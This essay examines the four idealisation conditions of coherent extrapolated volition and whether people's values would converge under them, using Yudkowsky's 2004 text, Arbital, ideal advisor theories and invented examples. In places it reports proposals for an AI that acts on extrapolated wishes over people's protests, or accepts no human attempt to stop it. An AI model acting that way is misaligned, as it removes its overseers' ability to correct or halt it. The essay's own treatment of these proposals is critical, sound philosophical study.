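# The idealisation conditions in coherent extrapolated volition, and whether people's values would converge under them

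## What is coherent extrapolated volition, and why does it need idealisation conditions?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a very powerful artificial intelligence should aim at. Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The AI would work out what human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had spent longer together. These four changes are the idealisation conditions. The AI would then act where the resulting wishes agree, rather than take orders from its owners or follow a moral code its programmers devised.

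### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but you want to help him and know that the diamond is in box B. You could tell him, open both boxes and let him look, or quietly move the diamond. You could even let him make the mistake so that he guesses more carefully next time. But it seems wrong to just hand him box A and consider the job done.

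Yudkowsky explains what is wrong with giving Fred box A in several ways. Fred will be disappointed, and he will predictably look back and wish he had picked the other box. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and named A only because of a guess. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B. CEV starts from this last idea, about what Fred would have chosen, and extends it much further.

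Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B. A person's volition is what they would choose under better conditions. Extrapolating it means making specified changes to a model of the person and working out what the changed person would want. People do this all the time without noticing. Arbital's page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew what was in the refrigerator.

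A harder question for Fred is what the code of a safe and benevolent AI should look like. Yudkowsky makes him a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of computers. To answer, Fred would need years of study. He would have to resolve moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and he might have to become more intelligent. Today's Fred might not recognise the man he became, and Freds whose lives had gone differently would probably write different AIs. Some of his present wishes would still carry over. He does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips.

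In the boxes example, one factual correction is enough and nobody will dispute which one to make. But in the code example, someone has to specify which changes to Fred improve his judgement and which replace him with someone else. The word "extrapolation" does not settle this. Yudkowsky points out that one could also use the word for a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads an answer from its waving leaves, though Fred would object to that.

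Arbital gives two reasons not to replace the idealisation conditions with the AI's prediction of what people will think in a thousand years. The AI's own actions would affect what people come to think, so it would partly be predicting its own behaviour. And if the AI did nothing, people might by then have tinkered with their own brains and accidentally left themselves in a state of bliss, so their later views wouldn't necessarily be better.

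Telling the AI to consult a "wiser" Fred also fails, because the AI would then need to know what wisdom is. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a nonsense word, "flongy", whose right definition you cannot find by asking what you would say if you were flongier. You can, however, ask what you would call wise if you knew more and thought faster, then put the same question to the person who results, and so on. The conditions must therefore describe a direction of improvement without assuming the answer that the improved person is supposed to supply. It is doubtful that all four do this, and "the people we wished we were" seems the most likely to fail.

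### The 2004 formula

Yudkowsky introduces the formula as poetry, and it reads that way. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is its wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and also if we "had grown up farther together". Taken one at a time:

- If we "knew more", we would hold the true beliefs that bear on the choice, as Fred would about box B.
- If we "thought faster", we would have had more time and more brainpower to spend on the problem, since Yudkowsky declares that the phrase also covers thinking smarter.
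- If we "were more the people we wished we were", we would have shed impulses we would rather not have and grown into traits we aspire to.
- If we "had grown up farther together", our views would have developed for longer, in contact with other people and not in a padded cell.

The formula has four more clauses. None of them changes the person, though people often confuse them with the clauses that do. Two cover what the AI should do with the results. It should act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", and where humankind's course is still unpredictable, it should keep options open and wait for people to decide. It should also act where wishes "cohere rather than interfere", which depends on the strength and clarity of the wishes as well as the number of people who have them.

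The remaining two clauses apply the procedure to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that Fred has a say in which of his desires count, so he can ask for a hatred to be left out. Yudkowsky says that "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" stands for the procedure's power to rewrite or replace itself.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky names three quantities that track different ways an extrapolation can go badly. He calls these quantities ad hoc and expects to replace them.

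Spread is unpredictability in your volition. You might predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one. If instead there is a 30% chance that you will want one, depending on quantum chance or on things nobody can compute, your volition about the banana is spread over two outcomes.

Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, if you got a banana you would not want it, and if you did not get one you would complain that you had wanted it. Even an AI that predicted both reactions exactly would have no way to satisfy you.

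Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. Your actual decision is at zero distance. A short-distance wish is one you would readily agree with once it was explained, like Fred's wish for box B. A medium-distance wish would seem obvious in retrospect, but only after long education and argument. A long-distance wish would be completely incomprehensible to your present self, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from merely outrageous.

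Yudkowsky wants CEV to extrapolate people's volition to at least medium distance, although he thinks a person helping a friend should stop at short distance. People, he argues, are bad at extrapolating each other and far too fond of running each other's lives "for their own good", so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. He also would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition over Fred's protests. He thinks a powerful AI is a different case. In his view, a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous, then grants it anyway because Fred told it to stop talking back, has done something close to murder. This defence depends on the AI being much better than people at extrapolating, and able to detect when it is not. He therefore requires that the AI not guess when spread and muddle grow too high. It should leave the problem pending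 and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way.

### An initial dynamic

Yudkowsky uses "dynamic" to mean a procedure that estimates people's volition from knowledge about them. CEV is an *initial* dynamic, the first such procedure, and its main task is to find out what should come next. Once the AI has a rough estimate of what humanity wants, it can ask what method of extrapolation humanity would prefer, or more broadly what code humanity would like it to run. The answer might be a constitution, a legislature, or no AI at all. The programmers therefore don't have to get everything right, as long as the first procedure works well enough for the AI to ask this very complicated question.

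This is also the background to an odd passage in which Yudkowsky calls his essay "already obsolete" two days after writing it. He had noticed that it mixed two purposes. One was to describe a procedure for asking humanity what it wants. The other was to sketch a "Nice Place to Live", a world that people might enjoy while an extrapolated volition ran in the background, with a small set of rules simple enough for everyone to learn. He decided that the sketch did not belong in the procedure, because its rules were guesses and some would be hard to remove once they were in. He put his own rules about how much agreement the AI needs before it acts in the same category, because a requirement to compromise can make it impossible to agree on getting rid of compromise. He declared only the mixture obsolete, but added that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

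### Why not a list of principles?

The obvious alternative is to write down what is good and have the AI pursue it. Yudkowsky calls such plans "Four Great Moral Principles" and has separate objections to them.

One problem with a list of commandments is that it will be too short. Suppose, he says, that the value a person places on a state of the world *x* is a sum of many components, U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) and so on, one for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. (He grants that people do not really have utility functions.) Ten commandments might at best give the AI approximations of ten components, V₁ to V₁₀. The AI would give no weight to U₁₁ to U₂₄₅, and a powerful AI would sacrifice them whenever doing so slightly increased V₁ to V₁₀. He cites the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect human beings from pain and danger and take away their liberty. His more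 pessimistic view is that commandments would not give the AI even these approximations, because a commandment makes sense only to a listener who already has a human mind.

The people who write the list may also be wrong. Yudkowsky observes that many people alive in 2004 could remember when black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and he asks how present customs will look in a few decades. Arbital makes the same point with the ancient Greeks. If they had built a superintelligence and given it their values, they would have told it to optimise for glorious deaths in battle. They could have avoided this by noticing that people change their minds for good reasons and designing the machine to follow those reasons, but not by trying harder to write down the right values.

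The complaint about power seems to matter most to Yudkowsky. He calls AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a bigger vote than anyone else. He tests this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are brilliant and sincerely afraid of ruining the future, and asking what advice they might accept from him. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, because they would tell him to adopt theirs. But each side could advise the other to extrapolate the volition of everyone in the world, and each could follow that advice while expecting to be vindicated.

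The argument shows that people who disagree about values might still agree on a procedure. Arbital compares them to two scientists who dispute the mass of the electron but both trust experiment to settle it. This comparison is somewhat too favourable to CEV, because the electron has a mass that both scientists can measure with the same apparatus, whereas nobody has shown that extrapolating the volitions of people who disagree would give the same result. Arbital itself concedes that two people may expect their extrapolated volitions to differ.

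Another difficulty is that a programmer chose the four conditions. Yudkowsky acknowledges this: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He answers that the procedure can correct itself, since idealised people who disliked the conditions could vote to change them. But those people are products of the conditions they would be judging. He also allows that different reasonable starting definitions might settle into different end points, each best by its own standard, and says this is fine so long as the result is a nice place to live. However, if the starting conditions steer the outcome, their exact content matters a good deal, and the chance to change them later only partly resolves the difficulty.

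### Its standing since

CEV has since become less a plan than a long-term goal. Arbital presents it as the ideal use of a superintelligence if you are extremely confident that you can align it, meaning that you can make it reliably pursue a complicated target. For a first attempt, Arbital recommends a far more modest "Task AGI", a generally capable AI that carries out limited jobs. CEV would be an open-ended mission with no human in charge, its definition is recursive, and even a phrase like "know more" seems complicated and value-laden when you try to specify it. Everybody in a project might instead agree to try CEV with their second AI.

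Yudkowsky is blunter in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He says a "CEV-style Sovereign", an AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes and accepts no human attempt to stop it, is "far out of reach for our first try". He thinks an AI that lets people correct it is also unworkable, but less so. In a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023, he went further and doubted that humans at their present level of intelligence should try to implement CEV at all, however long they had to think about it.

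These are doubts about whether anyone could safely build an AI guided by coherent extrapolated volition. They don't settle whether there is a fact about what humanity would want under the four conditions, a philosophical question that would remain even if nobody ever built an AI.

### Two questions about convergence

In a remark reproduced in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" is an instruction to act only on the parts of extrapolated volitions that are coherent, not a promise that the volitions will be coherent. According to the same page, people now often use "CEV" to mean what an idealised version of a single person would want, without reference to an AI or to agreement across humanity.

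Habryka (2026) uses it this way in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*. He imagines Putin secure, free to make himself smarter and wiser, and able to learn any fact he asks for, and guesses that the world Putin chose would probably be good. He also briefly allows that people might still diverge radically from one another as they reflect. The two views are consistent, because a claim about where Putin's reflection would lead doesn't imply that other people's would lead to the same place.

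"Would values converge?" can mean two things. One is whether a single person, improved in the four ways, would arrive at the same values whichever facts and arguments came first. The other is whether different people would arrive at the same values as each other. Suppose Fred ends up caring most about liberty whatever order he learns things in, and his neighbour Steve always ends up caring most about equality. Each has a definite volition, and the two conflict. Suppose instead that each of them could end up with either value, depending on which book he read first. Then they might agree, but neither has a definite volition for the AI to find.

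Before asking whether different people's values would converge, we have to ask whether one person's values would depend on the order in which he learns things. If Fred's and Steve's values each depend on the order of their lessons, then whether they agree depends on the orders chosen for them, and whoever chooses strongly influences the result.

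## What does each of the four conditions change?

We can't tell whether Fred's values depend on the order of his lessons until we specify the lessons. When a reader asked Yudkowsky how to extrapolate what a person would think, he described making a detailed model of the person's mind and predicting the effect of upgrades such as new knowledge, a year of thinking, or fifty years of growing up. The AI would only have to approximate the result, but he wanted the underlying question to be one of simple fact, so that the AI could be right or wrong about it.

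This standard is demanding, and it is a good test of each condition. If "knew more" could mean several changes to Fred that would lead him to want different things, the AI has no single fact to approximate.

### Knew more

Knowing more corrects beliefs and can leave the underlying wish unchanged, as with Fred's diamond. Many moral disagreements are also between people who share a wish but hold different beliefs about the facts. Two parents who both want fewer children to drown may disagree about whether the village should pay for a fence or for swimming lessons. If one of them is wrong about how many lives a fence saves, learning the truth could end the argument. Yudkowsky lists different guesses about simple questions of fact among the causes of disagreement, and he expects more knowledge to bring people's wishes closer together.

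Even in the box example, adding a fact may not settle what someone wants. Yudkowsky imagines a stubborn Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is mistaken about this sort of thing, yet would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition muddled. Adding the fact to a model of Fred would lead to a choice of box B, but it would override a refusal that he means. If you respected the refusal, he would be furious with you when he found box A empty.

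*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, argues that the phrases "knew more" and "thought faster" presuppose accuracy and competence, which we can check against the outside world today. We can't check the extrapolated wishes this way. The point about accuracy holds for the boxes, since anyone can open them, but it helps less with the choice of facts. You can check that everything Fred learned is true, but you can't measure whether he learned the facts that mattered, or learned them in the right way.

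Arbital avoids having to choose by supposing that people know everything the AI knows. But Fred cannot think about all of his million new facts at once, so something still has to determine which ones come to mind when he makes a decision.

The form in which someone learns a fact also matters. Suppose Fred is deciding whether to go on killing goats for meat. He could read the sentence "goats feel pain", watch a slaughter, or acquire a memory of one as vivid as if he had held the knife. Each would teach him something true, but they would probably move him by different amounts. Vividness can mislead, so the most vivid version may not give him the fullest knowledge. Someone who has watched a single operation, for example, may turn against surgery. Arbital describes the change as better knowledge of "declarative facts and expected outcomes". A declarative fact is one you can put in a sentence,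 which suggests that Fred gets the sentence about goats. This description also seems to leave out what it is like to go through something, which many people would consider the most important thing to know about poverty or grief.

### Thought faster

Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who wants to reach a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, the same person would predictably see and prefer an elegant method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. They needed only time to make better use of what they already knew. This condition therefore removes errors of reasoning, and Yudkowsky lists poor solutions to such problems as another cause of disagreement.

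The banana stays the goal throughout, but thinking can also change the goal. In Arbital's example, someone wants revenge on the Capulet family, and a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time might persuade them to give it up. Thinking is also hard to separate from knowing, as much of that talk would consist of facts about what feuds do. An AI that applied both changes together might not need to separate them, but it would still need to know how much of each to apply.

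The 2004 essay doesn't fix how much extra thinking to assume. Its banana example uses a week, and its imagined upgrade uses a year. The condition also covers thinking smarter, so the change might not be one of time at all. Yudkowsky limits the extra intelligence to "straightforward transforms of existing cognitive processes", such as giving them more neurons or more computing power. He seems to want to scale up Fred's own way of thinking rather than replace it. But it's not clear what counts as straightforward. If you doubled Fred's neurons, you would have to choose where to put the new ones, and a Fred who became much better at planning might want different things from one who became much better at imagining how Steve feels.

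Yudkowsky does use distance as a safeguard. The less the present Fred could understand of what the cleverer Fred wants, the more cautious the AI should be about promoting it. He also thinks the AI could adjust how far it extrapolates. He would accept a rule telling it to extrapolate until people's medium-distance wishes agreed, provided that their more distant selves did not veto the result. This is a reasonable way to look for something everybody could accept. However, if you choose the amount of thinking partly because people agree after that amount, their agreement is weaker evidence that they shared values all along.

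Arbital sets the amount much higher, with people thinking as fast as the AI and considering all the arguments. These presumably include dishonest arguments, and a superintelligence could find some very effective ones. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a companion page on what "right" means for a single person, therefore restricts the condition to arguments that don't hack the brain. Its example of such a hack is a pattern of rotating spirals that changes your mind without giving you a reason. The AI would use conditions that people would endorse to tell valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds.

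Nobody would endorse the spirals, but people may disagree about a moving speech or a photograph of one drowned child. Fred may think the photograph makes him see what he had been ignoring, while Steve thinks it stops him from taking into account the children who are not in it. Each would then consider different arguments, according to his own standard. More thought might also change these standards, and we would then have to decide whether to apply the old standard or the new one.

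### Were more the people we wished we were

A person who wants a cigarette may also want not to want one. The craving is a first-order desire, and the wish to be rid of it is a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. Yudkowsky observes that we may want things we don't want to want, and things we wouldn't want to want if we knew more and thought faster. Under this condition, the extrapolation changes people according to their wishes about their own character.

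He explains it with a story about Fred and Steve. In the simple version, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve, but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky says that murdering Steve on his behalf would not be helping Fred. (He adds that he would not do it in any case.)

In the harder version, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he must because Steve hurts people. Yudkowsky now supposes that we can look inside Fred's mind. Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Celestial beings are a myth of the Islets, where he lives, but when we extrapolate his growth, his wish to be free of hatred gets stronger over the years, even after he stops believing the myth. The history of his mind also shows that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that protecting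 others is a rationalisation. If we reduce the hatred in the model, Fred gives up the plan and is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

He classes this as a medium-distance extrapolation. He suspects that in a world where people routinely modified themselves, we would class it as short-distance and find Fred's regret no more mysterious than his regret about box A.

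Fred's horror after his hatred is weakened can't by itself show that the change was an improvement, because people usually disown the plans that came from a motive once it is weakened, whatever the motive was. If Fred's love for his children were weakened, he would disown his plans for them as well. The justification for weakening the hatred and leaving the love alone is that Fred himself wishes to be someone who doesn't hate.

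Yudkowsky distinguishes "human", which is what we are, from "humane", which is what we, being human, wish we were. He wants CEV to capture people's aspiration to be humane, with the standard coming from the people themselves. If a programmer told the AI to extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred, the idea that compassion is good and hatred is bad would itself have come from a human mind. Yudkowsky therefore argues that the AI should extrapolate the ability to make such judgements, so that the programmer need not guess in advance what they will be.

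But not everybody wishes to be kinder. Another Fred might admire ruthless men and be ashamed of the pity that keeps stopping him from killing Steve. If we weaken the pity, he kills Steve and is pleased with himself. We have made him more like the person he wished he were, just as Yudkowsky did for the first Fred. Yudkowsky could reply that an admiration for ruthlessness would not survive more knowledge and thought, and perhaps it usually wouldn't. But that is a prediction about people, and the words "the people we wished we were" don't guarantee it. A yearning to be better looks to Yudkowsky like a cultural universal, but he describes his grounds for thinking that most people have it as intuition, and as worthless reasoning.

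The original Fred is also more divided than the story suggests. He has a plan for tonight, a principle about hatred and a hope for the distant future. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how people's preferences change as they interact with AI, describes preferences as layered in roughly this way, by time horizon and level of abstraction, and argues that it is unclear which layer should be authoritative. Yudkowsky sides with the principle and the hope. This seems right about murder, but it's a doubtful general rule, because a stated principle can matter less to a person than his other preferences. Someone may have learned from his neighbours to say that he ought to be more ambitious, while everything he does shows that he would rather spend the afternoon with his friends. Arbital acknowledges this difficulty, noting that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of the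 self should control which others.

A related worry is that any change of character might seem justified, since the changed person will approve of what he now wants. Arbital deals with this by imagining a pill that would make you think it right to murder children in secret. On Arbital's account, your approval after taking the pill wouldn't make murder right, because what is right for you depends on extrapolating the mind you actually have. The person who has swallowed the pill wants something else. This protects Fred from changes that someone else imposes on him, but it doesn't help with the ruthless Fred, whose ideal is already his own.

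Some people, such as six-month-old babies, have no wish to become one sort of person rather than another. Yudkowsky fears that extrapolating a baby's own mind might produce a kind of super-infant rather than an adult. The idea that babies should grow up comes from their genes and their parents. This is one of his reasons for extrapolating humanity as a whole, which would count the parents' wishes too, instead of giving each individual a separate wish.

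For people who do have ideals, this condition could either narrow or widen the spread of their volition. Yudkowsky's example is someone who can't decide between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, but who would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer, so the change of character removes an uncertainty. But if you are unsure what kind of person you want to be, that doubt may affect hundreds or millions of your other decisions. A wish to be better can also take you very far from who you are now. Yudkowsky supposes an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would probably justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but might well not justify encouraging everyone to fill their lives with them.

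### Had grown up farther together

The condition that we "had grown up farther together" requires the extrapolation to include conversation, friendship, argument and other interactions between people over the years. The other three conditions could all apply to a person alone in Yudkowsky's padded cell.

He gives two reasons for including other people in the extrapolation. One is realism, since a model of you living without other people would not represent you accurately. The other is that some social forces make people nicer, and he wants the extrapolation to include them. We can add that other people correct mistakes which the other conditions might miss. Someone who reflects alone for decades may become very good at defending a view that another person could have quickly refuted.

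These reasons do not always favour the same kind of company. A realistic fifty years would contain propaganda, bullying and fashion as well as friendship. Yudkowsky accepts that the extrapolation should leave some of this out. He suggests that humanity's extrapolated volition may judge some influences not worth extrapolating, and that it need not search out the most appealing trash-talk television show. He says elsewhere that social forces are taken into account "if we want them to be". Other cases are harder. A missionary, an advertising campaign and a strict grandmother all change what people want, and people disagree about which of them do it in a good way. If the AI uses people's extrapolated wishes to decide which influences to include, it must already have settled some of these cases to extrapolate those wishes.

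The word "together" also leaves open who meets whom. Fred could spend the fifty years with the people of the Islets, who share most of his beliefs, or with a sample of everybody alive. He might meet Steve every day or never. The people he meets could be as they are now, or they could have already changed in the other three ways, and a Steve who had lost his own faults would presumably be a better influence. Since Yudkowsky is describing humanity's volition, he presumably means humanity as a whole, but no one can grow up with billions of people, so someone or something would have to arrange the meetings.

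These arrangements matter even more if people's preferences don't exist beforehand. *Constructive Alignment* argues that interaction constructs preferences rather than just revealing them. The paper warns that if an AI aims only to satisfy the preferences people express, we cannot tell whether it respects people or has shaped what they want so that they comply. The paper is about AI systems that deal with people directly, but the same problem would arise inside an extrapolation. If Fred has no settled view about how to treat strangers until he has lived among some, then whoever chooses those strangers helps form his view.

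Yudkowsky concedes that social interaction is probably impossible to predict in the real world, but claims that it is no harder to predict than one individual's volition. This seems too optimistic, because if the AI is wrong about how Steve would develop, it will also be wrong about everyone Steve would have influenced, and everyone they would have influenced in turn. Yudkowsky's fallback is for the AI to look for broad results that it can predict and to measure the spread of the rest. But there may not be much it can predict after fifty years of social interaction.

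He also claims less for this condition than one might expect. When he explains why people's volitions might agree, he mentions mistaken facts, bad reasoning, impulses that would matter less in the people we wished we were, and decisions we would want left out, but not the lack of a shared upbringing.

### Choosing what the extrapolation includes

The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" covers the decisions that people would want left out, so it lets Fred filter what goes into his volition. This filter overlaps with the wish to be a better person, but the two work differently. To change Fred's character, the AI would weaken his hatred in the model and see what he then wants. To apply the filter, it could leave Fred as he is and disregard the hatred, much as a judge who dislikes a defendant may try to give the dislike no weight. The filter might suit someone who has no wish to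 become a different person and only wants a bad mood kept out of a large decision.

Yudkowsky treats the filter separately because the AI has to apply it before extrapolating Fred's volition. But this makes it unclear which Fred should decide what to exclude. If we ask the present Fred, he may exclude a desire that he would have come to value, or keep one because he misunderstands it. For example, Fred thinks he is protecting people, so he might not realise that he has any hatred of Steve to exclude. A better-informed Fred would decide better, but the AI would have to do some of the extrapolation before applying the filter.

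### Arbital's version

Arbital's page on CEV, last updated in August 2023, replaces the four conditions with a list of three.

| The 2004 formula | Arbital's list |
|---|---|
| Knew more | Knew everything the AI knew |
| Thought faster | Could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Knew ourselves perfectly and had better self-control or self-modification ability |
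| Had grown up farther together | No counterpart |

The changes to knowledge and thinking make the conditions more definite but also more extreme. "More" could mean a little or a lot, whereas "everything the AI knew" is a definite amount once the AI is specified. Knowing that much would also change people far more than a week spent thinking about bananas.

The change to character is subtler. Arbital gives the example of a man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does it out of the goodness of his heart. If he could see a printout of all his emotions at work, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change his mind. He only has to learn that he is bitter, without anyone making him less so. This is easier to specify than the change to Fred, because there is presumably a fact about what the man feels, and nobody has to decide which of his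 traits to weaken.

However, it works only if the man already disapproves of acting out of bitterness. A man who saw the printout and said "Yes, I can't stand them" would carry on with his campaign. Arbital's version gives people better self-control and perhaps the power to modify themselves, but leaves it to them to use these abilities. In the 2004 version, the extrapolation takes account of their wish to be better from the start. For Fred, who longs to stop hating, the two versions should give much the same result. They could differ for someone who has an ideal but would keep putting off living up to it, even with the means to do so.

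Growing up together has no counterpart in Arbital's list. This may be partly because Arbital describes the same directions of change elsewhere on the page when discussing extrapolated volition "on an individual level". But the list of three comes from its definition of what existing humans collectively would want. Read literally, that definition extrapolates each person separately and then looks for wishes they share. Under that reading, the AI would have no reason to model Fred's conversations with Steve, except as a source of facts and arguments.

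Other summaries change the list of conditions in different ways. *Aligned to whom?*, a page from the online resources for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes people who knew more and were "more the kind of person they wish they were, and so on". This restores the wish about character but does not specify the remaining conditions. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, lists intelligence, wisdom, knowledge, reflection, less confusion and more time to deliberate. It omits growing up together and includes wisdom, which Yudkowsky wanted the other changes to define. *Position* describes a humanity that is more rational, knowledgeable and "united". "United" comes closest to "together", but it describes a result rather than years of shared life. People who have grown up together may still not be united, and an extrapolation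 that made them so would build in the agreement it was supposed to look for.

### Ruth and the burglars

A hypothetical example shows how the 2004 conditions apply to a single question. Ruth owns a hardware shop, and two men broke in and stole her tools and her late father's watch. She now thinks prisons should be deliberately unpleasant, because burglars deserve to suffer and will learn not to do it again if prison is bad enough.

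The first condition changes what Ruth knows. Suppose that, in her country, men who leave the harshest prisons commit more burglaries than similar men who leave the mild ones. Once she learns this, she has to give up the claim that harsh treatment teaches them anything, though she can still say that they deserve it. She might also learn what a month in solitary confinement is like, and what a burglary did to the elderly couple next door. The first pulls her towards leniency and the second towards harshness, so her view may depend on how vividly she learns each.

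Now Ruth gets time to think. Her nephew stole a car when he was seventeen, and she begged the court to be lenient because his father had beaten him. The burglars turn out to have had similar childhoods. After a few weeks she sees that she can't consistently excuse her nephew for this reason but not the burglars. She could decide that the burglars deserve less punishment or that she was too soft on her nephew, and consistency alone doesn't determine which. Suppose she can't bring herself to condemn the boy. She also thinks of something better than a harsh prison, which is to make the burglars work until they have paid for the tools. This is her version of the three ropes and the teddy bear. Part of her still wants them to be miserable while they work.

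Ruth is not proud of her spite. Her father kept up a grudge for forty years, and she has always wished to be less like him. If the AI weakens the spite in its model of her, she no longer cares whether the burglars are miserable. But suppliers have cheated her for years, and she would also love to be harder to push around. If the AI strengthens that trait instead, she may want the burglars to pay for the tools and also spend a year somewhere nasty. Let's say her wish to lose the spite is older and steadier, like Fred's hope of becoming a being who hates nobody, and the AI follows that wish. She now opposes deliberately harsh prisons.

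Finally, she spends another thirty years growing up with other people. Among former prisoners who have paid back the people they robbed, she would probably become surer of her new opinion. On a street where the break-ins continue and the neighbours talk of little else, some of her friends would be among those arguing that burglars should suffer, and they would all make the case much better than she ever did. If she grew up with all of humanity, she would meet both groups, but Yudkowsky doesn't say how many of the thirty years she would spend with each.

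## Do the conditions give one answer for a single person?

If Ruth could end up with different opinions of prisons depending on how the AI applied the four conditions, she may not have a single volition for the AI to find. Moral philosophers have long argued about a similar difficulty, because many have tried to explain what is good for a person by asking what an improved version of that person would want.

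### Ideal advisor theories

In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the man's good is what he "would want himself to want" if he had full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning.

Railton's roundabout phrase avoids a problem that crazy88 and a co-author describe in the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. If you want to see a film, it would be good for you to look up when it starts. But a fully informed version of you already knows the time, so doesn't want to look it up. Several philosophers therefore ask what the improved person would advise the actual person to do. Connie Rosati named these views ideal advisor theories.

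Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Sidgwick, Railton and Richard Brandt among the philosophers who developed or endorsed accounts based on full information. Other accounts require less information. Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, then asks which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. According to Sobel, Lewis required only that the idealised person could imagine the options with complete accuracy, without having to know every truth about them.

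CEV shares the central idea of ideal advisor theories, and its conditions "knew more" and "thought faster" are close to Railton's. CEV adds a change of character and years of growing up with others, and it lets the improved people revise the procedure. It also looks for wishes that many people share, whereas an ideal advisor tells one person what is good for them. The extra conditions give the AI more changes to make to Fred and more ways to make them.

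crazy88 and the co-author point out another difference. Most ideal advisor theorists want to define what is good for someone, so they need a plausible answer in every case. An AI that extrapolated one person's volition would only be trying to find out, with reasonable accuracy, what that person values. This is a fair reply to an objection about some exotic case, because a method can fail there and still be useful. But it doesn't help if Ruth has two equally good extrapolations that want opposite things, since the AI would then have no single answer to be roughly right about.

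### Learning first or reforming first

We can treat each condition as an operation on a mind. Let m be a person's present mind, K(m) that mind after it has learned some facts, R(m) that mind after it has become more like the mind it wishes to be, and W(m) what a mind wants. The order of the conditions doesn't matter only if learning and then reforming leads to the same wants as reforming and then learning, so that W(R(K(m))) = W(K(R(m))). The two need not be equal, just as adding three to a number and then doubling it gives a different result from doubling it first.

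Suppose Anders lives in a river town and resents the people from the far bank, but wishes he were fairer. The town is considering banning far-bank traders from its market, and Anders has not yet heard that men from the far bank committed eleven robberies there last year.

If he hears about the robberies first, they confirm what he has always suspected, and he comes to see his resentment as good judgement instead of a fault. He still wishes to be fair, but he now thinks mainly of fairness to the victims. When the AI makes him more the person he wishes he were, he gives up the jokes and the petty insults, and supports the ban with a clear conscience.

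If the AI makes him fairer first, he loses the resentment. Then he hears about the robberies and concludes that the robbers should go to prison. He sees no reason to stop anybody else from selling fish.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that his resentment starts at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Hearing about the robberies adds 3 if his resentment is at least 5, because he then takes them as typical of the far bank, and adds nothing if it is lower. Reform halves his resentment, but only while it is below 8, because at 8 or above he no longer sees anything to reform. If he hears about the robberies first, his resentment rises from 6 to 9 and stays there however often the AI repeats the reform. If the reform comes first, his resentment falls from 6 to 3. The robberies then add nothing, and further rounds of reform bring it close to 0.

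The result changes if reform halves his resentment whatever its level. Learning first then takes him from 6 to 9 and then to 4.5, which is still worse than the 3 he reaches by reforming first. But with more rounds both paths approach 0. So repeating the operations can remove the effect of order, provided that what Anders learns doesn't change what he counts as a fault. The problem in the original case is that the facts changed the ideal meant to guide his reform.

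The best reply is that the resentful Anders has made a mistake by judging thousands of people by what a few of them did. If he knew how many far-bank traders came to the market and stole nothing, and thought about it properly, he would correct himself. This is a good reply, and it probably applies to a lot of real prejudice.

However, it doesn't cover everything. Both versions of Anders might agree on every fact, including that the ban would prevent six robberies a year and make four hundred honest traders lose their stalls, and still disagree about whether that loss is acceptable. Arbital's requirement that people know everything the AI knows would settle how much Anders learns, but not what he cares about while he is learning it. The AI can't avoid the problem by alternating between giving him a little knowledge and a little reform, since that is also an order. There are 24 possible orders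 for four operations, and more than three million for ten facts.

If one order of evaluation fails to produce coherent wishes across humanity, Yudkowsky would let the AI try one other. If that also fails, he would have it conclude that humankind doesn't want anything in the required sense. He would not let it search every possible order, which is sensible because an AI that tried millions might find one that produced coherent wishes by luck.

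For a single person, the AI could run both orders and treat any disagreement as spread. But this would be a different kind of spread from the 30% chance of wanting a banana, which can come from chance events that will actually happen to you. No chance event decides whether Anders reforms before he learns, because the AI is only imagining the changes. If it said there was a 50% chance that he wants the ban, the number would reflect only how it had weighted the orders.

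### Can one mind compare every possible life?

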